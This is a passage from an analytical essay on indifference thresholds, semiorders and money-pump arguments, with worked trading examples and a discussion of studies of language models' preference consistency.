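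Thresholds that vary between pairs can also produce these patterns, so finding them would not prove that a model has several rankings. Not finding them would prove that it has a semiorder only if the sample was large enough to reveal them. Statistical tests of transitivity usually start by assuming it, and a test on a small sample tends not to reject that assumption. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead starts by assuming that transitivity fails, so rejecting the assumption is evidence for transitivity.

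Another approach is to fit a threshold model and see how well it predicts new answers. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows how to include Luce's threshold in a model that learns utilities from choices. Chawla and colleagues compared several rankings only with versions of the Bradley–Terry model, so a threshold model has not yet been tested on their data.

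No published study of language models appears to have tested for the four-option patterns. Chawla and colleagues' data would be a good place to start, since they cover every pair of 50 items in both orders. A researcher could average the answers from the two orders within each version of the prompt, mark the near-even pairs as ties, and count how often the forbidden patterns appear, if each pair has enough answers to identify ties reliably.

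## What a trader can take from an agent with a threshold

An agent with one utility scale and a fixed threshold gains money from the trader in every closed loop of trades if it accepts only trades it strictly prefers. If it also accepts ties, it can lose money on every loop for as long as the offers continue. The semiorder does not determine which policy the agent follows, because a tie gives the agent no reason to accept or refuse an offer.

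### Why a trader cannot force the loop

To compare trading losses with the threshold δ in Luce's model, suppose that utility is measured in dollars and that an agent holding item x and m dollars has total utility u(x) + m. The agent strictly prefers one holding to another if the first has a total more than δ higher. Suppose also that the agent judges each offer as if it were the last.

The agent starts with item x₁, trades it for x₂, and continues through n trades until it has x₁ again. In trade i it receives rᵢ dollars along with the new item, where a negative rᵢ means that it pays. If it accepts only trades it strictly prefers, then for every trade

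u(xᵢ₊₁) + rᵢ > u(xᵢ) + δ.

Now add up the n inequalities. The loop is closed, so each item's utility appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ > nδ.

Over the whole loop, the agent receives more than nδ from the trader.

For example, a collector values three prints, A, B and C, at $45, $37.50 and $30, and has a threshold of $10. The collector is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C because their values differ by $15, which is 1.5 times the threshold.

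| Trade | Change in the print's value | Terms the collector strictly prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | −$7.50 | The trader adds more than $17.50 |
| B for C | −$7.50 | The trader adds more than $17.50 |
| C for A | +$15 | The collector pays less than $5 |

The trader pays out more than $35 and gets back less than $5, a loss of more than $30 (3δ). Reversing the direction does not help, because the trader would then have to add more than $25 to the first trade and more than $2.50 to each of the other two, which again totals more than $30.

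The exact figure depends on the assumption that money adds to utility, but the trader would lose money even without that assumption. Each accepted trade gives the agent a holding it strictly prefers to the previous one. Strict preference in a semiorder is transitive, so the agent strictly prefers its final holding to its first. Both holdings contain the same item, so the agent must end with more money, unless it sometimes prefers less money to more.

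This result rules out what Gustafsson calls a *forcing* money pump, in which the agent is rationally required to accept every step. In a *permitting* pump, the agent is rationally allowed to accept every step, and the pump is *non-forcing* if the agent may also refuse at least one. An agent that judges each offer separately only has to accept the offers it strictly prefers. A loop made up entirely of such offers is a forcing pump against the dean's candidate, who has cyclic preferences, but the trader would lose money by offering one to an agent with a threshold.

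A trader can therefore profit from the collector only by relying on ties. This makes the pump non-forcing, and Gustafsson considers such pumps implausible as exploitation schemes. The collector may accept one trade and refuse the next, leaving the trader with a different item and no payment.

### How much an agent can lose by accepting ties

Two holdings tie when their totals differ by at most δ, so an agent that accepts tied offers can lose up to δ in a single trade and up to nδ over a loop of n ties. The trader could charge the collector $2.50 to swap A for B, $2.50 to swap B for C, and $25 to swap C for A. Each trade lowers the collector's total by exactly $10, so each counts as a tie, and one loop costs the collector $30. The trader can repeat the loop until the collector runs out of money.

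The trader can do this with only one print. Print A also ties with print A and $10 less, so a collector who accepts every tied offer will give the trader $10 for nothing whenever asked. Such an agent loses money because its threshold applies to money and it accepts every tie, not because its ranking of the prints is intransitive.

The usual pump for a tie triad requires less of the agent. *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts a loop as a money pump even if the agent is indifferent to some of the trades, as long as at least one is advantageous and none is disadvantageous. In this version the collector swaps A for B and B for C for free, then pays up to $4.99 for the one advantageous trade, C for A. The price has to be less than $5 because A is worth $15 more than C and the collector needs to come out more than $10 ahead.

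The collector's loss is greatest after the two free swaps, when it has given up a print it values at $45 for one it values at $30. The last trade makes up for most of this, since the collector pays less than $5 to get the $15 back. A trader who could sell print A elsewhere for $45 would do better to stop after the second swap. So a collector that refuses to continue partway round may still have lost value.

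We can find the most that any loop can cost by counting the two types of trade. A strictly preferred trade raises the agent's total by more than δ, and a tie lowers it by at most δ. If a loop contains s strictly preferred trades and t ties, with at least one strictly preferred trade, the agent loses

less than (t − s)δ.

This adds prices to Dziewulski's result that ties must outnumber strict steps in any loop that contains a strict step. Replacing a tie with a strictly preferred trade lowers the limit on the agent's loss by 2δ. In a three-item loop with one strictly preferred trade, the limit is (2 − 1)δ = δ, even if the trader also charges for the ties. The collector always loses less than $10 in a single loop of this kind.

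Longer chains can cost the collector more. Suppose the series has a fourth print, and each print is worth 0.9δ, or $9, less than the one before. The collector can trade down through three ties to a print worth 2.7δ less than the first, and will then pay anything below 1.7δ, or $17, to get the first print back. The table shows the limits for chains of different lengths.

| Items in the loop | Ties on the way down | Price of the return, items 0.9δ apart | Limit for any spacing |
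|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Below 0.8δ | Below δ |
| 4 | 3 | Below 1.7δ | Below 2δ |
| 5 | 4 | Below 2.6δ | Below 3δ |
| 11 | 10 | Below 8δ | Below 9δ |

Dziewulski's median estimate of the threshold was about 7% for households with inconsistent purchases. If the same threshold applied to trades in $100 baskets of food, δ would be about $7. A loop through three baskets, in which the household strictly prefers the final trade back to the first basket, would then cost it less than $7.

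A preference may be too narrow for the trader to profit from. If print A were worth only $10.02 more than C, the collector would pay one cent for the return, and a trader who could not charge less than a dollar would get nothing. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar point about cyclic preferences. A trader could try to charge less than the smallest coin by asking for a small chance of a payment, but would also need a physical method of generating an extremely low probability. An agent whose margins were smaller than any sum it could pay might go round a cycle forever without losing money.

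*Money pumping* also distinguishes *strong* pumps from *weak* ones. A strong pump returns both parties to their starting situation, with the same assets, so the trader can repeat it immediately. A weak pump leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, but an uncertain event may have happened in the meantime, so the trader may not be able to repeat it immediately. The collector's loop is a strong pump. Each round leaves the collector with print A, and the value of the prints does not depend on how much money it has left, so the same offers work again.

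### Agents that overlook small sums and agents that don't

So far, the collector's threshold has applied to money as well as prints. Print A ties with print A and $4.90 less, because the totals differ by less than $10. This collector's view of money is *blurred*. Another collector might have the same threshold when it compares different prints but always prefer more money when the print is the same. Its view of money is *exact*.

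A trader cannot force either collector round a loop of trades. Both strictly prefer one print to another only if the advantage is more than δ, so the proof applies to every trade that changes the print. If the trader adds a step that leaves the print the same, the exact collector strictly prefers that step only if it is paid, which increases the trader's loss.

They differ in how they rank the result of a loop that includes ties. Suppose each makes the two free swaps and then pays $4.90 to get print A back.

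| After | Total paid | Blurred collector | Exact collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop | $4.90 | Ties the result with its start | Prefers its start |
| Two loops | $9.80 | Ties the result with its start | Prefers its start |
| Three loops | $14.70 | Prefers its start | Prefers its start |
| One loop of four prints at $16 | $16.00 | Prefers its start | Prefers its start |

This affects whether the loop shows that the agent is irrational. The money pump argument rests on what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, which says that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The principle applies only if the agent prefers keeping the thing for free to paying for it. After one loop of three prints, the exact collector has that preference but the blurred collector doesn't, so the blurred collector is no worse off by its own preferences, even though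 it has paid the trader $4.90.

That defence fails at the third loop, which brings the total loss to $14.70, more than the threshold. The blurred collector now strictly prefers what it had at the start, although the loss from each loop seemed too small to matter. Its successive holdings, print A with less money each time, form a tie triad of their own. It still accepts the next offer because it compares that offer only with what it holds now.

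The exact collector seems more realistic for an agent that can do arithmetic, but its preferences are not a semiorder. It prefers print A to print A with $1 less, and likewise for print B. The two prints are worth $45 and $37.50, so each version of A ties with each version of B. This is the two-and-two pattern, which violates intervality. The exact collector's threshold depends on both options in a comparison, as in Koida's model. It drops to zero when both options contain the same print.

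An agent that accepts every tie can be exploited even if it compares amounts of money exactly. The exact collector will not hand over $10 for nothing, but will pay $10 to swap one print for another of equal value to the collector, because different prints with totals $10 apart still tie. The trader can then reverse the swap for another $10, leaving the collector with the original print and $20 less.

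### Breaking ties with a small bonus

A trader might try to turn a non-forcing pump into a forcing one by making each tied offer slightly better. *Money pumping* suggests adding a tiny trinket to every indifferent trade, which makes the trade advantageous, and getting the trinkets back later. The post therefore concludes that, in most situations, there is little practical difference between pumps that use ties and pumps in which every trade is advantageous, although some unusual preferences need the distinction.

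Suppose the smallest bonus did break every tie. The collector would strictly prefer B and a cent to A, so it would make the trade. It would then trade B for C and another cent, and finally give up C and $1 to get A back. The collector would strictly prefer each trade to keeping what it had, and the trader would make 98 cents.

The method fails against an agent with a threshold. A cent is not enough to break the tie between A and B, because the collector strictly prefers the swap only if the trader adds more than $17.50. In general, the bonus must exceed δ plus any utility the collector loses in the swap. The collector pays less than $5 for the last trade, so the trader cannot recover the bonuses there. If the trader asks for them back separately, the collector will refuse any request it strictly disprefers.

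Gustafsson's version uses small losses instead of bonuses. It assumes that if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers Y to a soured version of Y, then it also prefers X to the soured Y. Applied to a tie triad with A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C, the argument has three steps:

- The agent strictly prefers A to C, so it still prefers A to C if A costs slightly more. Call this version A⁻.
- B ties with A, so by the assumption the agent prefers B to A⁻. It also prefers a very slightly soured version of B, called B⁻, to A⁻.
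- C ties with B, so by the assumption the agent prefers C to B⁻.

The result is a strict cycle, A⁻ ≻ C ≻ B⁻ ≻ A⁻, which the ordinary money pumps can exploit.

The collector does not satisfy the assumption. If A⁻ is print A with a $1 charge, it is worth $44 to the collector, and print B is worth $37.50. Under the assumption, the collector must prefer B to A⁻. But the collector is indifferent between them, and if it could detect the difference, it would prefer A⁻. The last step fails in the same way, because C is worth $7.50 less than B, and a small charge for B would not make C worth more than B.

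Gustafsson objected in 2010 that the small-bonus method assumes what it should prove. A person may be indifferent between a trip to California and a trip to Florida, with or without a small bonus added to the Florida trip, yet prefer Florida with the bonus to Florida without it. These three options form a tie triad. Someone who accepts such preferences as rational will reject the claim that a small bonus must break a tie, so the method cannot persuade them that tie triads are irrational.

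In his 2022 book, he concedes the same point about the version with small losses, using trips to Austin and Boston as his example. The assumption about soured options is a special case of transitivity, which the argument is supposed to establish. Philosophers had already discussed tie triads as a difficulty in their own right, which Lehrer and Wagner (1985) call the semi-order problem in *Intransitive indifference*.

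The assumption is reasonable when a tie means exactly equal value. If two banknotes are worth the same, a one-cent charge for one of them should make the agent choose the other. But on a single utility scale, the two ties in a tie triad cannot both be exact equalities, because A and C would then have equal utility too. At least one of the tied pairs must differ in utility, and a small bonus may not outweigh that difference. The small-bonus method can therefore fail on the ties that cause intransitivity.

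Gustafsson has other arguments against tie triads. One uses lotteries to turn the triads into strict cycles, and another adapts a money pump for agents that plan ahead. Neither depends on a small bonus that breaks every tie.

### Three ways to settle a tie

An agent without memory can follow one of three simple rules when an offer is tied: keep what it has, choose at random, or accept. For the collector with three prints and a $10 threshold, each rule gives a different average loss per offer. The table assumes that the trader repeats an offer until the collector accepts it, and that the random rule is a fair coin toss.

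| Rule for ties | Offers needed per loop | Loss per offer if ties are free and the return costs $4.90 | Loss per offer if the trader charges the most it can for every tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what you hold | The loop never starts | $0 | $0 |
| Choose at random | 5 or 6 on average | $0.98 | $5.00 |
| Accept | 3 | $1.63 | $10.00 |

Against the random rule, the trader needs an average of two offers for each of the two free ties and one for the return, for a total of five. When the trader charges the most it can, the return is also a tie, so the average rises to six. Choosing at random slows the trader down but does not stop the losses. If the trader could make each offer only once, the collector would accept both free trades a quarter of the time.

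*Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) compares choosing at random with deliberately selecting an option. If an agent has no view about the relative value of two options, choosing between them at random can lead to a money pump, and deliberate selection can avoid the loss. If the agent judges the options equally valuable, random choice does no worse than deliberate selection, according to the paper's abstract.

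The collector's ties do not fit neatly into either group. The collector compares the prints on one scale, so they are not incomparable, but it ignores differences of up to $10, so tied prints need not be equally valuable. Choosing at random between two prints worth $40 each costs nothing, but choosing at random between A and B costs an average of $3.75 compared with taking A, and lets the trader move the collector towards the return trade. Danan's reassuring result covers exact ties but not every tie in a semiorder.

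If the collector keeps what it holds unless it strictly prefers the trade, it is completely protected from this kind of pump, because the loop theorem then applies. Mandler (2025) defends this policy more generally in *The Rationality of Choice*. He argues that an agent can violate completeness or transitivity, which economists usually require of rational preferences, without harming itself, as long as it keeps what it has unless offered a clearly superior option.

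The policy makes the agent's choices depend on what it already has. A collector offered a swap between prints A and B keeps whichever one it started with. The same rule creates a gap between buying and selling prices. The collector values print B at $37.50, so it will buy B only for less than $27.50 and sell it only for more than $47.50. Behavioural economists have found similar gaps in people and classify them as anomalies, but Mandler argues that they are consequences of rational choice.

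An agent that follows this policy misses some gains. A collector who holds B and refuses a free swap for A gives up $7.50. Each refused tie loses the agent at most δ, because it would have accepted any offer better by more than δ. A collector who also applies the threshold to money would even turn down a gift of $5, being indifferent between having the money and not having it. A collector who values money exactly would take the gift but still refuse the swap.

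These missed gains can add up. An agent that turns down a hundred separate offers, each worth $8 to it, forgoes $800. Gains can also add up along a single sequence of trades. Suppose a collector holds C and can reach A only by first accepting B. It refuses B because B ties with C, so it never gets the chance to trade B for A and ends up $15 worse off than it could have been. It would have accepted a direct offer of A. Mandler's policy protects an agent from ending up with something worse than it had, but does not guarantee that the agent finds the best available sequence of trades.

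A fixed tie-breaking rule could avoid both problems, but only if it follows the agent's underlying utilities. A collector who always chose the smaller of two tied prints might form a cycle of strict preferences, like the coffee drinker who broke ties by taking less sugar.

A safer rule is to compare both options with a third. Gustafsson points out that someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two can still tell the cups apart indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes noticeably different from a cup with three. The collector can likewise infer the order of all three options from a tie triad in a semiorder. It can therefore refuse both downward swaps and accept both upward ones without remembering any earlier trade.

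If money is blurred and the threshold is perfectly sharp, this method can reveal any difference between two prints. The collector imagines a third print at different prices until it finds one at which it prefers A to the third print but does not prefer B to it. An agent that settled all its ties this way would trade as if it had no threshold. The method is less reliable if the threshold varies between comparisons, and it requires the agent to make comparisons that the trader has not asked for.

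## Turning indifference into a strict cycle with bundles and lotteries

A trader cannot force an agent with an indifference threshold to trade around a loop of single items, because some of the swaps are ties and the agent may refuse them. Several philosophers and economists have tried to make the classic money pump work by combining tied items into packages, so that the agent strictly prefers each package to the one it already holds. Whether this succeeds depends on whether the agent applies its threshold to the whole package or to each part.

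### Three boxes of ornaments

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that an agent who overlooks small differences can have intransitive strict preferences when options have several dimensions. In a simple example that the philosopher George Schumm gave in 1987, a shopper chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. The table adapts the example to Luce's model by giving each ball a utility of 0, 0.75δ or 1.5δ, where δ is the shopper's threshold.

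| Box | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5δ | 0.75δ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5δ | 0.75δ |
| 3 | 0.75δ | 0 | 1.5δ |

The shopper compares the boxes one colour at a time. Box 1 has a noticeably better red ball than box 2, and the other two colours tie, so the shopper prefers box 1. Likewise, the shopper prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. The boxes therefore form a strict cycle, even though the balls of each colour form only a tie triad.

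Two colours would not be enough. In any loop through a semiorder that contains a strict step, ties outnumber strict steps. So if no swap makes either colour noticeably worse, the shopper can get a noticeably better ball of a given colour in fewer than half of the swaps, and at least one swap would noticeably improve neither colour.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected in 1993 that the example requires three tie triads with the same pattern, one for each colour, and Gustafsson later made the same point. A shopper who has a tie triad among red balls but ranks green and blue balls transitively has no such cycle. Schumm's example therefore does not show that a single tie triad makes an agent exploitable.

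### Three tickets from one tie triad

Gustafsson's construction, published in 2010, needs only one tie triad. It replaces the three colours with three chance events.

The collector values prints A, B and C at $45, $37.50 and $30 and has a threshold δ of $10. Measured from print C, their utilities are 1.5δ, 0.75δ and 0. A trader offers three tickets for a wheel with three equal sectors. Each ticket wins a different print in each sector.

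| Ticket | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Gustafsson ranks the tickets using a *dominance principle*. One gamble is strictly better than another if its outcome is at least as preferred in every event and strictly preferred in at least one event with positive probability. The events must not depend on which gamble the agent chooses.

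| Comparison | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 2 with ticket 1 | B ~ A | C ~ B | A ≻ C | Ticket 2 is better |
| Ticket 3 with ticket 2 | C ~ B | A ≻ C | B ~ A | Ticket 3 is better |
| Ticket 1 with ticket 3 | A ≻ C | B ~ A | C ~ B | Ticket 1 is better |

The collector now has a strict cycle over tickets. The same table works for mixed triads, and Gustafsson's 2022 book extends it to longer chains. For example, the series of 1,000 cups of coffee would need 1,000 gambles and 1,000 events.

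Gustafsson argues that the dominance principle does not assume what the argument is meant to prove. The trips to Austin and Boston are a counterexample to the claim that a small loss must break a tie, but not to dominance, which concerns gambles. Someone who thinks tie triads are rational therefore has no immediate reason to reject the principle.

But with these tickets, that principle conflicts with another plausible one, that only the prizes and their probabilities matter. The sectors are equal, so every ticket gives a one-third chance of each print, and an agent who follows the second principle would treat the tickets as equivalent. In Koida's model, for example, two lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes are a single option, so an agent cannot prefer one to the other. This conflict never arises with fully transitive preferences, but an agent with a tie triad must give up one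 of the two principles.

### A threshold on the whole package

Suppose the agent adds up the utilities in a package, or averages them if the package is a lottery, and applies its threshold to the result. Each box of ornaments has a total utility of 2.25δ, and each ticket has an expected utility of (1.5δ + 0.75δ + 0)/3 = 0.75δ. All three boxes tie, and so do all three tickets, so there is no cycle for the trader to exploit.

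This agent breaks Gustafsson's dominance principle, which would require it to prefer ticket 2 to ticket 1. The violation costs nothing here, because the collector would gain $15 in sector 3 by swapping ticket 1 for ticket 2 but lose $7.50 in each of the other sectors. The principle treats those losses as zero because each is below the threshold, although together they cancel the gain.

In other cases, the same rule makes the collector refuse a free chance of something better. Suppose the collector holds print C and the trader offers a free ticket that wins print A in sector 1 and print C in the other two. The ticket cannot leave the collector worse off and has a one-in-three chance of a gain worth $15. But its expected advantage is only $5, so it ties with print C, and a collector who keeps what it has in a tie will turn it down. The expected loss is small, but the refusal is hard to defend.

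Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, distinguishes this kind of dominance from a weaker version, which applies only when one gamble's outcome is strictly preferred in every event. An agent with a threshold on expected utility satisfies the weaker version, because an advantage of more than δ in every sector gives an average advantage of more than δ. According to Mongin, only the weaker version has universal support. Critics of the stronger version point to games in which players who apply it repeatedly rule out very natural equilibria. That criticism does not seem to apply to the collector, whose outcome depends on a wheel rather than on other players.

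The agent could, however, accept a narrower form of the stronger version, preferring one ticket to another whenever the two win the same print in some sectors and the first wins a strictly preferred print in all the others. Otherwise, it would apply its threshold to expected utility. This agent would accept the free ticket. It would still treat Gustafsson's three tickets as tied, since no two of them win the same print in any sector. Its strict preferences cannot cycle, because it strictly prefers one ticket to another only when the first has higher expected utility.

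This suggests that Gustafsson's argument depends crucially on counting a tie as no loss. That assumption would be harmless if A and B were exactly equal in value. In a semiorder, a tie can hide a loss of up to δ, and the collector can discover such losses by comparing both prints with a third. Someone who knows this has a reason not to count the two ties in each comparison as neutral.

Economists have found a similar tension between thresholds and the *independence axiom*, which requires a preference between two lotteries to remain the same when both are mixed with a third. The collector prefers A to C because their utilities differ by 1.5δ. Mixing each equally with C turns A into a coin flip between A and C, and leaves C unchanged. The difference is then only 0.75δ, so the collector is indifferent. Fishburn found in 1968 that a semiorder over lotteries can satisfy the standard axiom only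 if indifference is transitive.

Koida therefore weakens the axiom so that mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but not the reverse. Together with other conditions, this allows a constant threshold on expected utility. Under the full axiom, the only possible thresholds are zero and infinity. Neither fits ordinary limits on perception, because the agent would either notice every difference in expected utility, however small, or never prefer one lottery to another.

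### A threshold on each part

If the agent instead ignores small differences in each colour or sector before combining them, it satisfies Gustafsson's dominance principle. When it compares tickets 1 and 2, it treats the two losses of 0.75δ as zero and counts the gain of 1.5δ in full. Its preferences therefore form the cycle, and a forcing money pump can exploit it.

Dominance alone would make the collector pay $2.50 for each swap of tickets. In two sectors, the new ticket wins a print worth $7.50 less, so the total loss is $10, which is exactly the threshold, and the outcomes still tie. In the third sector, the collector gains $15 and pays $2.50, for a net gain of $12.50, which exceeds the threshold. The collector therefore strictly prefers every swap. After three swaps it has its original ticket back and is $7.50 (0.75δ) poorer, and the trader can start again.

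A collector that is exact about money is no better protected, because its threshold still applies when it compares different prints, and every sector in these swaps involves two different prints.

Judging each part separately also increases the loss that the collector can treat as a single tie. If the collector swaps ten prints at once for ten others worth $9 less each, every pair ties, so the two packages tie despite the $90 loss. If the threshold applied to the total instead, the loss in a tie could be no more than $10.

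Tversky proved a more general result. In his *additive difference model*, an agent compares two options on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. When options have three or more attributes, the agent's preferences are transitive only if every conversion is linear, so that doubling a difference always doubles its weight. Even a gradual tendency to discount small differences, of which a sharp threshold is a limiting case, must therefore produce a cycle among some options.

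With two attributes, the conversions need not be linear for preferences to be transitive, but they must have the same form apart from a change of scale. They differ in form for an employer who has a threshold on intelligence but not on experience, so the employer can have cyclic preferences about job applicants, as in Tversky's lexicographic semiorder.

Tversky thought that shoppers sometimes reason this way. A car buyer starts with a basic model for $2,089 and adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167. The difference seems negligible, as do the next $47 for a radio and $64 for power brakes. After several more additions, the car costs $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic car, because the extras together are not worth $504.

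Despite such cases, comparing options part by part can be a sensible way to save effort. It is easier to compare two salaries than to work out the combined value of a salary and a location, and an option that is slightly better in every respect is immediately obvious. Tversky doubted that the method was irrational, given the effort the alternatives take and how accurate they are. He also pointed out that people who use such shortcuts assume the world is not designed to exploit them, an assumption that may be false when a trader chooses the packages.

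### What if the agent distrusts the wheel?

Mongin raised two objections to the lottery construction. One is that the trader cannot control how probable the agent considers each event. The collector may doubt that the wheel works as described and give one sector a probability of zero. Ticket 1 beats ticket 3 only because of sector 1, so if the collector thinks sector 1 is impossible, dominance no longer requires it to prefer ticket 1, and the cycle disappears.

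Mongin describes the remaining preferences as a well-behaved ordering, with ticket 3 above ticket 2 above ticket 1. But tickets 1 and 3 win tied prints in both sectors the collector still thinks possible, and Mongin later adopts the rule, in the same paper, that two bets tie if their outcomes tie in every event. Under that rule, the preferences form a mixed triad: ticket 3 ≻ ticket 2 ≻ ticket 1, and ticket 1 ~ ticket 3. The dean's scheme still fails against a mixed triad, so the objection works, but the preferences are not transitive.

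The objection applies only to a rather suspicious agent. Dominance requires the collector to believe that each of the three sectors could come up, not that they are equally likely. A trader could let the collector inspect the wheel or bring its own.

Mongin's other objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on the event itself. He imagines a rock climber choosing among Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres). The climb is a year away, and the climber does not know how fit he will be.

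| Fitness next year | Attitude to the three climbs |
|---|---|
| Excellent | All are equally dull, so they tie |
| Mediocre | All are equally horrendous, so they tie |
| Fair | Neighbouring heights tie, but he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso |

If the trader uses the three levels of fitness as the events, the climber has a strict preference in only one of them. He prefers ticket 2 to ticket 1 because it gives him Mont Blanc rather than Gran Paradiso when his fitness is fair, but the other two comparisons are ties, so the tickets form a tie triad just as the mountains did. Mongin shows that a cycle requires at least three strict preferences across the events, and that three are enough if the trader can rearrange the prizes.

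The trader could use a coloured wheel instead of the climber's fitness. Mongin replies that the difficulty remains, because the climber is still uncertain about his fitness. There are now nine possible states, one for each combination of colour and fitness, and within each colour his preferences depend on his fitness.

However, the wheel restores the cycle if the climber does not care about its colours and thinks each colour could come up in a year when his fitness is fair. He then prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso in three of the nine states, which gives the three strict preferences Mongin's condition requires, and all the mountains tie in the other six. If the prizes depend only on the colour, each ticket is strictly better than another in one state and tied with it in the other eight, so dominance produces the same cycle as before.

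Mongin concludes that Gustafsson's argument is valid but restricted in scope. The restriction seems minor, because a trader needs only one random device that the agent trusts and has no feelings about. The argument's reliance on the dominance principle is a more important limit, because an agent that applies its threshold to the whole package has a reason to reject that principle. Gustafsson's argument therefore succeeds against agents that ignore small differences in each part separately. For agents that apply the threshold to the whole package, it shows only that they must sometimes treat two gambles as tied when one has a noticeable advantage in some event and no noticeable disadvantage in any other.

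### Which threshold do language models have?

No study appears to have tested language models on packages like the three boxes, and the evidence that bears on the question is mixed.

The most direct evidence for thresholds on parts comes from Song and colleagues' experiment with gambles. About two thirds of the cycles ran in the direction that a threshold on one attribute predicts, although the pattern varied between models.

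*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on choices between outcomes in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. A utility ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and area. A single scale therefore describes most of these choices, but this doesn't show that the models judge options by their totals across attributes. An agent with thresholds on separate attributes can also follow a single ranking most of the time, because its cycles may appear only among carefully constructed options.

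A single scale did less well when the options were flights, apartments and hotels. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for an item. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, and the inconsistencies were large and persistent. Thresholds on price, location or other attributes could contribute to these inconsistencies, but so could many other faults. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, which may differ from the models' own.

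Buchanan and Foster found that adding a strictly dominated third portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of two others, but seldom changed which one it preferred. A model that gave each portfolio a fixed total utility would not react to the addition. The same models almost always rejected portfolios that were worse in both return and risk. If some of those portfolios were only slightly worse, rejecting them would be evidence against a constant threshold on total utility and for Koida's model, in which an agent notices a small advantage when nothing offsets it.

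If the threshold comes from position bias, however, it acts as a constant bonus for the option listed first. The model adds this bonus to the option's overall score, so the threshold applies to the whole bundle. Many of the ties in published experiments may be of this kind, and combining the options into bundles would not turn them into a cycle.

A researcher could test this with three apartments that differ in rent, commuting time and size. For each attribute, the researcher would first find a difference that the model treats as a tie but notices when doubled. The researcher would then rotate the best, middle and worst values among the apartments, as in the boxes of ornaments, and ask about each pair in both orders. A model with a threshold on the total would treat all three as tied, while a model with a threshold on each attribute would produce a strict cycle.

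The layout of the question could affect the result. Tversky expected people to judge by totals when they see one option at a time, and attribute by attribute when they see one attribute at a time. A model might likewise produce ties when it reads three separate descriptions and a cycle when it reads the same facts in a comparison table.

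## Agents that plan ahead, and ties that a small loss does not break

An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid the dean's scheme by working out in advance where the trades lead. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump still exploits such an agent, by getting it to make one payment at the start. To exploit an agent with a tie triad as well, Gustafsson needs further premises about small losses. A semiorder violates these premises, but an agent can satisfy them if it has a threshold between different items and still notices every dollar.

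### Reasoning back from the last trade

*Backward induction* means predicting one's choice at the last decision, using that prediction to settle the decision before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose the dean's candidate knows that the offers will be C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $20 a trade, and that any refusal ends the trading. The candidate would accept the last trade, because A is better than B. Accepting B at the second step therefore means ending with A after paying $60 in total, while refusing means keeping C after paying $20. The candidate prefers the second outcome, and so makes one trade and stops.

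Rabinowicz (2000) showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a more persistent trader can defeat this reasoning. Suppose the dean makes a total of three offers and repeats any that the candidate refuses. Refusing B at the second step no longer means ending with C, because the candidate would accept B when the dean offered it again. The candidate must now choose between ending with B and paying a fee to end with A, and prefers to pay for A.

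Gustafsson thinks this version can still be challenged. It assumes that the candidate would act rationally, and expect to keep doing so, even after making an irrational choice. Someone who has just acted irrationally may have good reason to doubt that they will act rationally later, and if they predict different later trades, the pump can fail.

### Paying before the first trade

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed this weakness with the *Upfront Money Pump*. The candidate starts with A, and the dealings end once it accepts any offer.

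| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses | What the candidate would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A and pays $20 | Offer 2 | Accept, because A is worth $20 more than B |
| 2 | Swaps A for B | Offer 3 | Accept, because refusing leads to C |
| 3 | Swaps A for C | Keeps A for free | Accept, because C is better than A |

The reasoning starts at the bottom of the table, with the third offer. The candidate would take C at that offer, so it would take B at the second, and so it pays $20 at the first. Refusing all three offers would have left it with A for free.

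The argument relies less on assuming that the candidate will be rational later, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings. Suppose the candidate could reach the third offer without an irrational choice. The candidate would then have known at the second offer that C came next, which would have made refusing B irrational and contradicted the supposition. The same reasoning shows that refusing the first offer is irrational. Gustafsson raises the payment above $1,000,000 by adding earlier rounds, as long as adding a penny to every option leaves the preferences unchanged.

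Paying $20 at the first offer may well be sensible for someone who expects to end up with B otherwise. Gustafsson agrees, and says that his target is the preferences that put the candidate in this position. He states six premises:

- *Backward induction.* A rational agent reasons this way at any point it can reach without an irrational choice.
- *Unexploitability.* It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.
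- *Continuity.* If X ≻ Y, some soured version of X is worse than X but still better than Y.
- *Decision-tree separability.* Whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on options that have gone.
- *Possibility.* The agent could face this series of offers.
- *Preferential invulnerability.* If a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

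The last premise makes it irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet such a trader.

### Turning ties into a cycle

The Upfront Money Pump does not work on a tie triad. Suppose a trader asks the collector for $1 to keep print A, then offers C for A, and finally offers B for A. The collector might accept or refuse the last offer because A and B tie, so refusing C leads to A or B. One of these is better than C and the other is no worse, so the collector refuses C and has no reason to pay the $1.

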